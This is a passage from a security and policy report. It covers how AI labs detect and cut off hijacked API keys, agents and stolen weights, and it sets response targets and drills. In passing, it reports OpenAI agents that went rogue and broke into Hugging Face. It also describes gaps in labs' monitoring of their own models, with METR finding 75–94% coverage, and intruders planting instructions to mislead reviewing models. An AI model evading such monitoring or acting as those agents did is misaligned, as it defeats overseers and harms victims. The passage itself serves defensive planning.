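Combining signals also helps. Suppose the lab has two cruder detectors, one for location and one for working hours, and each catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If their errors are independent and the lab acts only when both flag a session, it gets 81 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 13 is real. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because an employee who flies from Paris to Tokyo will set off both detectors.

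Mandiant advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because one criminal group can hand a victim over to another within seconds. It also advises them to look for connections between events instead of reviewing alerts one at a time. A lab with 10,000 false alarms a day can't treat every alert as urgent, so it has to use those connections to identify which alerts need an urgent response.

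Anthropic faced a similar detection problem when it searched for other break-ins during tests. After finding the fourth case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts, and the search ended with the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

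Anthropic deliberately made its search broad, so the ratio is little guide to how accurate a detector could be. But the search does show that AI can do most of the checking, since no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. A similar second stage could run continuously on customers' sessions, although the lab would have to pay for the computing and accept that the reviewing model will miss some intruders. An intruder might also try to mislead the model with instructions hidden in the session.

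### Block, slow down or ask a person

After an alert, the lab can block the session at once, slow it down or send it to a person to review.

Blocking takes no time, but every false alarm interrupts a legitimate user. With the first detector above, the lab would block 111 legitimate sessions for each hijacked one. If each wrongful block costs a customer $50 in lost work, blocking is worthwhile only when stopping a hijacked session prevents more than about $5,600 of harm on average. A hijacked agent that can pay bills or deploy code could easily cause that much harm, but a chatbot that answers questions about recipes is unlikely to.

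The harm that blocking causes also depends on what the lab blocks. Refusing one answer about a dangerous virus doesn't affect most customers, but disabling the API key of a hospital that uses the model in patient care could harm patients. A lab can therefore block a single answer on much weaker evidence than it needs to shut off an account.

Slowing the session gives a reviewer more time. Suppose an attack needs three hours of work by the model and the alert comes after one hour. If the lab cuts the session to a tenth of its normal speed, the remaining two hours of work take 20 hours, and a reviewer who gets to the alert eight hours later can still stop the attack. Most legitimate customers would rather have temporarily slow service than none.

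Slowing access to the model works best against harm that accumulates, such as copying records or training another model on its answers. An expert who needs only one more answer will still get it. An intruder may also notice the slowdown and switch to another key, or rush to use the passwords already stolen.

Human review makes the fewest mistakes if the reviewer has enough information, but how long it takes depends on the queue. The fastest way to settle a doubtful case may be to ask the customer whether the activity is theirs. The lab should ask through a phone number or contact it had before the alert, because an intruder with a hijacked session may be able to read and answer messages sent to the account.

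### Where detectors see little

Intruders can hide their requests among the owner's, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did with stolen keys. An owner can make this harder by using a separate key for each program, because normal use varies much less for a key used only to translate product descriptions than for one the whole company shares.

An operator can hide the scale of its work by splitting it among accounts. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. At 15 headlines and three stories per batch, that is about 100 batches. If the operator used the accounts equally, each produced three or four batches, and a detector that needed five from one account would not have flagged any of them. To see all 100, the lab has to link the accounts by something they share, such as the wording of a prompt or a payment card. Anthropic linked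 the 70 fake news sites in a similar way, through their shared hosting setup.

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, since nobody can steal or demand records that don't exist. A filter can still check each message as it passes through, but investigators can't go back and look for anything it missed. The January break-in and the three before it were discovered by searching transcripts, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had kept none.

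Stored prompts matter most for detecting slow misuse. If an intruder asks one suspicious question a day for a week, a lab can read all seven together only if it has stored them. Otherwise it has to judge each question alone, unless its agreement with the customer lets it keep a count of warnings for each key without keeping the text. The customer can also store its own records, which an investigator could request. An account that combines zero data retention with weaker safety filters gives the lab very little evidence of misuse, so the account needs the strictest checks on who is using it.

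When a customer reaches the model through a partner's cloud, evidence of a takeover is spread among three companies. The cloud provider may know that an access key is now being used from another continent, the lab may know that the prompts resemble those of a known criminal group, and the customer knows that none of its staff work at 3 a.m. Each clue could be too weak to act on alone. Unless the companies have already agreed to share warnings automatically, the detection delay includes the time one company takes to find the right person at another.

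A lab can also disable its own monitoring by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic's report conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

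Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own teams had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from other contractor use. Anthropic could run this search only because it still had the raw transcripts. The search came too late to withhold any answers, the oldest of which had been given 11 months before the gap closed.

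### What METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders rarely check a lab's monitoring, but in October 2026 METR published separate assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both concern misbehavior by the labs' own models, but someone who hijacked an employee's agent would face much the same monitoring.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is right, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, not because of the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

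METR calls the review relatively lightweight. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback before publication led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

Some of the weakness came from incomplete coverage. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the public version, notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks records after the event, did not include all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. Before METR's review came out, Anthropic had said that it was extending this monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Wider coverage would make it harder for an intruder to avoid monitoring, but offline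 checks can still come too late for an attack that takes minutes.

METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A detector that catches 90% of hijacked sessions in the eligible traffic would catch between 68% and 85% of all hijacked sessions, if they are spread evenly over all traffic. An intruder who knows which traffic is unmonitored can evade the detector by using only that traffic.

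## Revoking keys, sessions and accounts

Disabling a stolen key may take one click, but the intruder may also have open sessions, running jobs and other credentials that the defender doesn't know about.

### The order of a cutoff

The defender should start by preserving evidence, because some of it is harder to read once the key is deleted. The security company Aikido found that Google's logs label requests made with any deleted key "UNKNOWN", so an investigator can't easily tell which key someone was trying to use. Stopping automatic log deletion and saving a list of open sessions should take only a few minutes, and one person can do both while another disables the key.

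A revoked key may keep working for a while because a large provider checks keys on many servers, and some of them may hold a cached (temporarily stored) record that the key is valid. *Google API keys can remain usable for up to 23 minutes* (Johnson, 2026) reports Aikido's finding that a Google key could still be used that long after its owner deleted it. Meanwhile, an intruder could run up charges or copy files the customer had uploaded to Google's Gemini models. The thief who made half a million requests in eight hours could make about 24,000 more in 23 minutes at the same rate. A defender should therefore test the old key and treat the intruder's access through it as ended only when the key fails.

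Revoking a key may not end open sessions or running jobs. If a service checks the key only when a job starts, an agent with a four-hour task can continue for up to four hours after the key is revoked. If 20 employees share one login, the defender may be unable to tell which session is the intruder's and have to end them all. A customer may reach the same model both directly and through a partner's cloud, with separate credentials for each. The lab can disable its own key, but it may have to ask the cloud provider to disable the other.

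The defender then has to find any credentials the intruder has created. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates made cloud keys in victims' accounts, developer keys, forged sessions and login codes, and hidden ways into networks, all to outlast a change of keys. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 automatically registered its own devices with victims' organizations so that the devices looked like company equipment. A practical search covers every key, account, device and scheduled job created since the intruder's first action. If the defender dates that action a week too late, the search will miss whatever the intruder created during that week.

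Making this search before disabling anything can make sense against a spy who has been reading mail for four months. An intruder who loses one key knows that someone has noticed and may rush to use the others, while one more day of reading adds little to the loss. If the intruder controls an agent that can pay bills, disabling access first is better, because the intruder could move money during the search.

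The defender also has to close the original point of entry before restoring the customer's access, or the intruder can steal the replacement key the same way. The intruder may also ask for a new key, so the lab should send the replacement through a contact it had before the intrusion. The new key should have only the permissions the customer needs.

### What a one-hour token does

An ordinary API key works until someone disables it, but a token that expires limits how long a thief can use it, even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a company's software gets a new one-hour token at 2:00 and a thief copies it at 2:20. The token stops working at 3:00, so the thief can use it for 40 minutes. A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average and an hour at most.

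An hour is still long compared with how quickly thieves find leaked keys. *We leaked 75 AWS keys to see who watches private repos* describes an experiment in which researchers put working Amazon keys in private GitHub repositories and then made the repositories public. The earliest action came after six minutes, and most first visits came around minute eight. If the keys had been one-hour tokens leaked at random points in their lives, about 87% would still have worked at minute eight, compared with 47% of 15-minute tokens.

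Many attacks also take less than an hour. The intruder in the Sysdig case gained administrator rights in eight minutes, and could then have used those rights to create a key that never expires.

Expiry doesn't stop a thief who can renew the token. To save people from logging in every hour, many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to get new access tokens. A thief who has both can request a new access token at 2:55, another at 3:55, and so on, and will have used about 500 after three weeks. GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage. To stop this, the defender has to cancel the refresh token as well.

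The intruder in the METR theft used one long-lived key for three weeks. With one-hour tokens, the intruder could still have asked METR's agent for a new one every hour, but only while the server was open to the internet. The theft would probably have ended within an hour after METR closed the server.

### Keys that work only under certain conditions

A key's owner can also restrict where it works and what it can do.

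| The key works only | What this stops | How an intruder can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| On one device | Using a copy elsewhere | Work from the victim's device or register another |
| From the company's network | Reselling access to outsiders | Work from inside the network |
| With one model | Switching to a more capable model | Steal a key for the better model |
| Up to a spending limit | Heavy use | Stay under the limit or remove it |

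Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 recommends network restrictions, spending limits and short-lived tokens. It also reports that criminals use stolen developer accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits, and switch off alerts and logs. A limit therefore protects a company only if the account that uses the key can't change the limit.

Restricting which models a key can access is easy and helps prevent serious harm. A program that translates product descriptions doesn't need a model that can find software flaws, so its key shouldn't give access to one.

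### Who disables a leaked key, and how fast

The fastest revocations happen without any action by the key's owner. GitHub scans public code for strings that look like keys and reports them to the issuing companies. Anthropic joined this program in August 2024. According to GitHub (2024), Anthropic revokes the exposed keys it receives and notifies the users. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) says these reports are automatic, but the announcement of Anthropic's participation sets no deadline for revocation.

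A revocation would have to take effect within six minutes to stop the fastest outsiders in the 75-key test. Amazon locked keys in that test after a signal from GitHub, but outsiders still used the keys 139 times. Most of these uses only checked repeatedly that a key worked, and five probed the account behind it. Some outsiders used keys after the researchers had made the folders private again, so a leaked key needs to be disabled even if it has been hidden.

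The protection depends heavily on where the key leaks. Truffle Security found that Amazon keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on two similar sites, GitLab and Bitbucket. Google may also have a system for blocking leaked keys, but the evidence is thin. Anand, a programmer, found leaked Google keys that were already blocked and guessed why.

When a key is exposed on an ordinary website, the owner usually has to revoke it. In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), researchers told website owners about exposed keys, and the owners revoked 55% of the Amazon keys, the highest share for any service. With OpenAI keys, they more often deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so any stolen copies would still work.

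None of this helps when a thief takes a key from private storage. The two Amazon keys stolen in October 2026 came from companies' stored secrets, which GitHub's scanner couldn't check.

### Coming back after a ban

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for life scientists and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the platform's users still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

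The effect of a ban depends on how long the intruder takes to replace the lost access. The table shows how long it takes to finish ten hours of work with the model if the lab revokes each key after a fixed time and the intruder can pick up where they left off.

| Each key lasts | Total time if a new key takes an hour to get | Total time if it takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 hours | 10 hours |
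| 2 hours | 14 hours | 12 days |
| 15 minutes | 49 hours | 117 days |

An attacker with access to a reseller's stock of stolen keys might replace a revoked key in minutes, and then even the bottom row adds little. Revoking keys faster works best if the lab also makes new access slower to get.

One way is to check identities, which Anthropic can do when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. It bans accounts that fail the check. This probably stops casual buyers. But GTG-50020, the criminal group that attacked AI companies, had software that opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces and automatically got through their identity checks. The same methods might work against an AI lab.

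A provider can also find all of an operator's accounts and ban them together. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that copied Claude's abilities, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days, so banning one would have removed less than 0.4% of them. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to one organization instead of banning them individually.

Cheap replacement keys matter much less when the intruder has hijacked an agent, because another stolen AI key gives access to a model but not to the victim's mailbox or bank account. Revoking the agent's credentials can therefore end the attack on that victim, unless the intruder has copied or created others. With hijacked inference, revocation mainly protects the key's owner from a larger bill and only pauses the intruder's attacks on other people.

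### Cutting off the wrong customer

The faster a lab cuts off accounts, the more often it will cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an alert on a large company's account has a 10% chance of being real, a hijacking would cause $1 million of harm, and an hour without the model would cost the company $250,000. Cutting off the account for an hour would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm, which is less than it would cost. Restricting the account's key to the company's usual network might cost $5,000 in disrupted work and, if it stops 80% of intruders, would prevent an average of $80,000 of harm.

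People could die if customers such as hospitals lost access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the lab list these customers in advance, so that they keep access when it restricts everyone else, and agree on a fallback for each. Hospitals need a fallback anyway, because a fault can also make a model unavailable. On July 17, 2026, a fault stopped users from selecting Claude Fable 5 in an incident that lasted an hour and 11 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

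Customers exempt from cutoffs are also attractive targets for attackers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected but cuts off everyone because attackers could break into the approved accounts. A lab that exempts hospitals from automatic cutoffs should therefore limit what the hospitals' keys can do and have someone available to call the hospitals at any hour.

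Restricting an account in stages avoids some of these problems. After a weak alert on a hospital's account, the lab could block only the actions that could cause harm soonest, such as making payments and creating new keys. If the evidence grows stronger, it could restrict the key to the hospital's network and usual model, then issue a replacement and disable the old key. These steps might cause the hospital little disruption.

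A staged cutoff has to block the attack before it succeeds, though. If each of three stages takes 20 minutes to approve, the full cutoff takes an hour, and an attack that needs 40 minutes will succeed unless an early stage blocks it. The lab should cut off all access at once when an agent is already moving money or deleting data.

### Withdrawing a whole model

As a last resort, a lab can switch a model off for everyone. Anthropic had to do this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, not about an intruder.

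Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, and Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable about once a minute until the model stopped responding. The other times come from status notices.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended access |
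| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's last successful request |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's first failed request |

For this user, the withdrawal took four hours and 38 minutes, longer than several of the cyberattacks described earlier. Anthropic probably spent much of that time reading the order and deciding what to do, and other users may have lost access sooner, so the technical steps alone could take far less time. But a lab facing an emergency would also need time to decide, which it could reduce by settling in advance who may order a withdrawal and on what evidence.

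The suspension notice would also have warned an intruder before access ended. Anthropic posted it, as reproduced in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), 69 minutes before Willison lost access. An intruder who saw it would have had over an hour to finish what they were doing. Amazon's notice, in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), came 36 minutes after Anthropic's, so a lab also has to arrange with its partners to cut access at the same moment.

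The withdrawal also affected other companies' products. Notion, which makes workplace software, disabled Fable and moved customers' agents to the older Opus 4.8 (Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026)). Requests to Fable through the web-hosting company Netlify failed (Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026)). Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the disruption but would also have let an intruder keep using those models. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days, and was due to return to some partner clouds later.

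Anthropic withdrew Fable only three days after releasing it, so few customers can have come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals, those of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. They fear that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. Withdrawing a model over one stolen key would be out of proportion. Withdrawal makes sense only if the possible harm is extreme and intruders are getting new access faster than the lab can revoke it.

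### What the intruder keeps

An intruder who has been completely cut off still has everything they copied. Some of it loses its value if its owners act in time. A company can change its stolen passwords, and the more than 40 companies whose login tokens the ShinyHunters affiliates collected could make those tokens useless by ending the sessions, but only after someone told them about the theft. The lab should therefore use the saved evidence to work out what the intruder took and warn the owners the same day. People can't easily change national identity numbers taken from stolen databases, and nobody can revoke answers the intruder saved or weights they copied.

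## Setting response targets for a lab

A lab can use the times to harm from the earlier sections to decide how quickly it must detect an intruder. The time available ranges from minutes to weeks, and some harms happen too quickly for detection to prevent them.

### From a time to harm to a target

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a route and a harm, such as a stolen key and a break-in at another company.
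2. Take the short end of the time range for that harm, since a lab that can stop the fastest intruders can also stop slower ones.
3. Subtract a cutoff time that the lab has measured in a test.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of failure.
5. Solve the first section's formula for the mean detection latency.

The last step comes down to

longest acceptable mean detection latency = (time to harm − cutoff time) / ln(1 / chance of failure)

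where ln is the natural logarithm. If the lab wants to prevent 90% of attempts, the chance of failure is 0.1 and the divisor is about 2.3.

The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one developer token to control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If the cutoff takes 30 minutes, that leaves 2.5 hours for detection, so the mean detection latency can be at most about 65 minutes. The affiliates' theft of login tokens for over 40 companies took about 34 hours, which allows a mean latency of about 14.5 hours. For an operator who needs ten weeks to build a network of fake news sites, the limit on mean latency is about 30 days.

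The table shows the longest acceptable mean for other combinations, again for 90% prevention.

| Time to harm | 5-minute cutoff | 30-minute cutoff | 2-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6.5 minutes | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 hour | 24 minutes | 13 minutes | Impossible |
| 3 hours | 76 minutes | 65 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 10 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 34 hours | 14.7 hours | 14.5 hours | 13.9 hours |
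| 10 weeks | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The cutoff time matters a great deal for attacks that take less than about three hours, but hardly at all for longer ones. A lab has to measure it by testing, because some delays only show up when someone tries the old key. Aikido found that a deleted Google key could keep working for 23 minutes, and a delay that long would leave only seven minutes of a 30-minute cutoff for all the other steps.

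The acceptable chance of failure should depend on the harm. For the three-hour attack, a lab that accepts a 50% chance of failure can take 3.6 hours on average to notice, but a lab that accepts a 1% chance must notice in 33 minutes on average. A lab might accept a 10% chance of failure for the theft of one company's database and 1% for the theft of its best model's weights.

In practice, detection doesn't happen at the constant rate the formula assumes, so the lab should use the mean for planning but state the target as the share of takeovers that get a response in time. For the three-hour attack, the target would be for someone to act on an alert within 2.5 hours in at least 90% of takeovers.

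### Where no detection speed is enough

The next table gives the longest acceptable mean detection latency for each route and kind of harm, using the same calculation with a 30-minute cutoff and 90% prevention.

| Route | Cyber harm | Biological harm | Influence harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked inference | 65 minutes for a three-hour attack. **No speed is enough** for a 20-minute attack | 24 days for a novice, 6.7 hours for a team that wants a research plan. **No speed is enough** for an expert with one or two questions | 26 days for a network of fake sites that takes two months to build |
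| Hijacked agent | 10.6 hours if the agent can only read documents. **No speed is enough** if it can pay bills, delete data or deploy code | As for hijacked inference | 2.4 hours for a chatbot that needs six hours to spread a false claim. **No speed is enough** for a false alert from a trusted account |
| Stolen weights | 1.7 hours on an open line, 43 days if a limit stretches the copying to 100 days. **No speed is enough** once copying ends | The same | The same |

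Where no response is fast enough, something other than detection has to prevent the harm. Filters have to stop the expert's questions, and outbound limits have to slow the copying of weights. An agent's owner can limit its permissions, delay large payments and require a second person to approve urgent posts. The lab could also automate the cutoff to stop the 20-minute cyberattack. If that reduced the cutoff time to five minutes, a mean detection latency of 6.5 minutes would be enough, though probably few labs could achieve that latency.

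When an alert arrives, the lab usually doesn't know what the intruder wants. A thief who sends 100 requests a day might be testing a key for resale or asking about a virus. The lab should therefore respond to every takeover by a given route within the shortest achievable target in that route's row. For hijacked inference this is 65 minutes, even though the lab would have weeks if it knew the intruder was building fake news sites.

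A customer account with access to a more capable model or weaker filters needs its own calculation, as does an agent that gains a new permission. For example, if an agent that reads documents gains the ability to pay bills, its target changes from 10.6 hours to one the lab cannot meet, however fast its detection.

### Reporting deadlines

The existing rules say when a lab has to report an incident, but they don't say how quickly it has to stop one.

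California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to comply with that framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A lab that writes a 65-minute target into its framework may therefore break the law by missing the target, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the number out.

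New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does, and the time starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists New York's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Illinois's law also covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

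Companies can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. The code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets different deadlines for different harms, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

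*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would require developers to report an incident to a government agency as soon as they discover it, and within 24 hours at the latest.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
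| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Ortega's proposal | Not law | 24 hours |

A lab can meet all of these deadlines without preventing any harm. Suppose a thief finishes copying a model's weights on March 1 and the lab notices on May 1. If the lab follows the EU code, it has until May 6 to report the theft, more than two months after the copying ended. It might never have to report the theft to California or New York, because both states require a report of weight theft alone only if it causes death or injury. A lab can also cut off an intruder in ten minutes and still break the law by reporting the incident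 too late.

The EU code is the most useful of these rules for measuring speed. A company's first report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best estimate, and say what the company did in response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Dates are too coarse to measure a three-hour attack, but they would show that an intruder had used a key for three weeks.

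### The case for 24 hours

Ortega chose a 24-hour reporting deadline as a compromise. A developer needs time to consult experts and understand what happened, but the agency may need to act quickly to limit the damage. Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, laboratories must report the escape of an engineered organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

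Under the proposal, the agency would also handle containment by coordinating an emergency response where necessary. The speed of such responses varies widely in Ortega's historical examples. US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. In 1979, Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant about 56 hours after the reactor's meltdown.

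A 24-hour deadline for notifying the authorities is too long for a three-hour cyberattack, and only the lab can cut off access to its model in time. Notifying them could still help in a biological case, where they might have months to find someone who already has the model's answers.

Ortega also defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, even if nobody got hurt. If a lab claims that only approved researchers can use its unfiltered biology model, someone hijacking a researcher's account would count. Ortega acknowledges that this gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review the case before the model is released.

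The definition has already mattered in California. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August 2026, OpenAI itself called for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

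California may add a containment rule. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, mentions AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Experts then advised the state on changes to its laws, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. Under these recommendations, which are not yet law, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A shutdown rule would be most useful if it required companies to demonstrate how long the shutdown takes.

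### The 1-10-60 rule and what labs publish

In 2018, the security company CrowdStrike promoted the 1-10-60 rule as a response target: detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and contain it within 60. Breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine, then averaged about two hours, so a company that met the rule would usually have contained the intrusion before it spread. By 2025 the average had fallen to 29 minutes, and an intruder would usually have reached a second machine before a company that took the full hour could contain them.

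The rule still has two advantages over a legal deadline. It includes containment, and it sets a limit for each stage, so a company can tell which stage is slow. But it applies the same limits to every intrusion. One minute is far stricter than necessary against a novice who needs eight weeks of help, and an hour is far too long when an agent can empty an account in ten minutes.

AI labs don't appear to publish comparable targets for how quickly they detect and cut off unauthorized control, or regular figures on their performance. Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked clear, detailed plans for handling incidents after a model's release. The companies have since revised their policies, and California now requires them to describe how they respond to incidents, but the public evidence on how quickly they respond still consists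 of individual cases.

The most informative case is OpenAI's misbehaving agent. Detection took at most 18 minutes, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. With a cutoff that slow, a lab would need an average detection time of 13 minutes to stop 90% of three-hour attacks. OpenAI's detection was close to that, so a faster cutoff would probably help the company more than faster detection. We can't tell from one case whether OpenAI is usually this fast. The agent was also OpenAI's own, so the company could examine it without first asking a customer what was normal.

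### The first minutes, hours and days

A 30-minute cutoff leaves no time for a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs decide in advance what will trigger a response and who may order it, and suggest a round-the-clock security team. In one of their hypothetical incidents, the team's manager escalates to the company's security chief and arranges an emergency meeting. That could work for the influence campaign in their example, but a three-hour attack might end before the meeting starts.

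The person on duty should be able to cut off any single key, session or account without asking anyone, except for customers such as hospitals, for whom the lab should have agreed on narrower restrictions in advance. Withdrawing a whole model affects far more people, so an executive should make that decision, or a named deputy if the executive doesn't answer within five minutes.

The schedule below assumes a hijacked key or agent. For stolen weights, the lab should block the outgoing connection first, before identifying who is using it.

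| Time after the alert | What the lab does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Saves the evidence and blocks payments, deletions and new keys where it controls them | Software, following rules the lab set in advance |
| 5 to 30 minutes | Cuts off the intruder and checks that the old access fails | The person on duty |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | Looks for linked accounts, and warns partners and any victims who can still protect themselves | The incident leader |
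| 4 to 24 hours | Warns other labs and completes any urgent reports to government | The incident leader, with a lawyer |
| Days 2 to 15 | Works out what the intruder kept, files the remaining reports and has an outsider check the findings | Executives |

A lab should take any of these steps earlier if waiting would do more harm than acting by mistake. The ShinyHunters affiliates collected about one set of login tokens a minute, so a warning to the companies concerned would be most useful within the first hour. The warning can say just that the lab believes an intruder has these tokens and that the company should end the sessions now, with an explanation to follow.

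Other labs need a warning because an intruder who loses access to one model may switch to another, as the life-science platform that Anthropic banned was already set up to do. The warning should include details that help a lab recognize the intruder, such as payment cards, network addresses and the wording of repeated prompts, but not the customer's private data or the dangerous answers. The labs should agree on a channel for warnings and settle the legal questions beforehand, because their lawyers are unlikely to resolve them in a few hours.

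The lab should call the authorities as soon as it has a credible reason to believe lives are in danger, without using the full 24 hours. The first report should separate what the lab observed from what it suspects. For example, "this account asked 30 questions about one virus" is an observation, while "the user is planning an attack" is a suspicion that may be wrong.

Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays and illness. A small lab could share a night team with a security company, but only if that team has permission to cut off access.

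### Drills and measurements

A lab can find out whether it meets its targets by staging takeovers. For example, it could give a trusted outsider the key to a test account with a history of realistic traffic. The outsider uses the key from a new location and imitates the stages of an attack against a practice network. The response team doesn't know about the drill. The lab records the times of the first unauthorized request, the alert that someone acted on, and the first failed request after the cutoff.

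Some drills should take place at 3 a.m. or on holidays, and some should go through a partner's cloud. Others should leave behind a second key or a scheduled job, to test whether the team finds it. A drill for stolen weights can use a dummy file as large as the real one. It could imitate the non-state attacker described in the EU code, a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. A separate drill should start with an employee's access.

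A few successful drills prove little. A lab that passes ten out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it stops at least 90% of attacks like those in the drills, it has to pass 29 drills in a row, or 45 out of 46. At one a week, 29 drills take more than six months, so a lab needs to run small automated drills every day and can run elaborate ones only a few times a year.

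The lab should report these figures for each route:

- the share of drills and real takeovers in which the alert came early enough
- the cutoff time that 95% of cases stayed under, measured until the old access failed
- the share of traffic that the monitoring covers
- the number of real takeovers that outsiders noticed first
- the number of legitimate customers the lab cut off, and how long it took to restore them

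Low coverage can make a target impossible to meet. If hijackings are spread evenly over all traffic, a lab with 75% coverage, the low end of METR's estimate for OpenAI's internal agents, can't stop 90% of them however fast it acts. With 94% coverage, the high end, it would have to stop nearly 96% of the hijackings it can see. For the three-hour attack, that stricter requirement lowers the acceptable mean detection latency from 65 minutes to about 48.

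Drills can't measure everything, because their designers imitate attacks they already know about. Real takeovers are the better test but harder to time, since the lab has to search its records for the first unauthorized request. If the lab no longer has the records, it should count the case as a failure instead of leaving it out.

### How a target can go wrong

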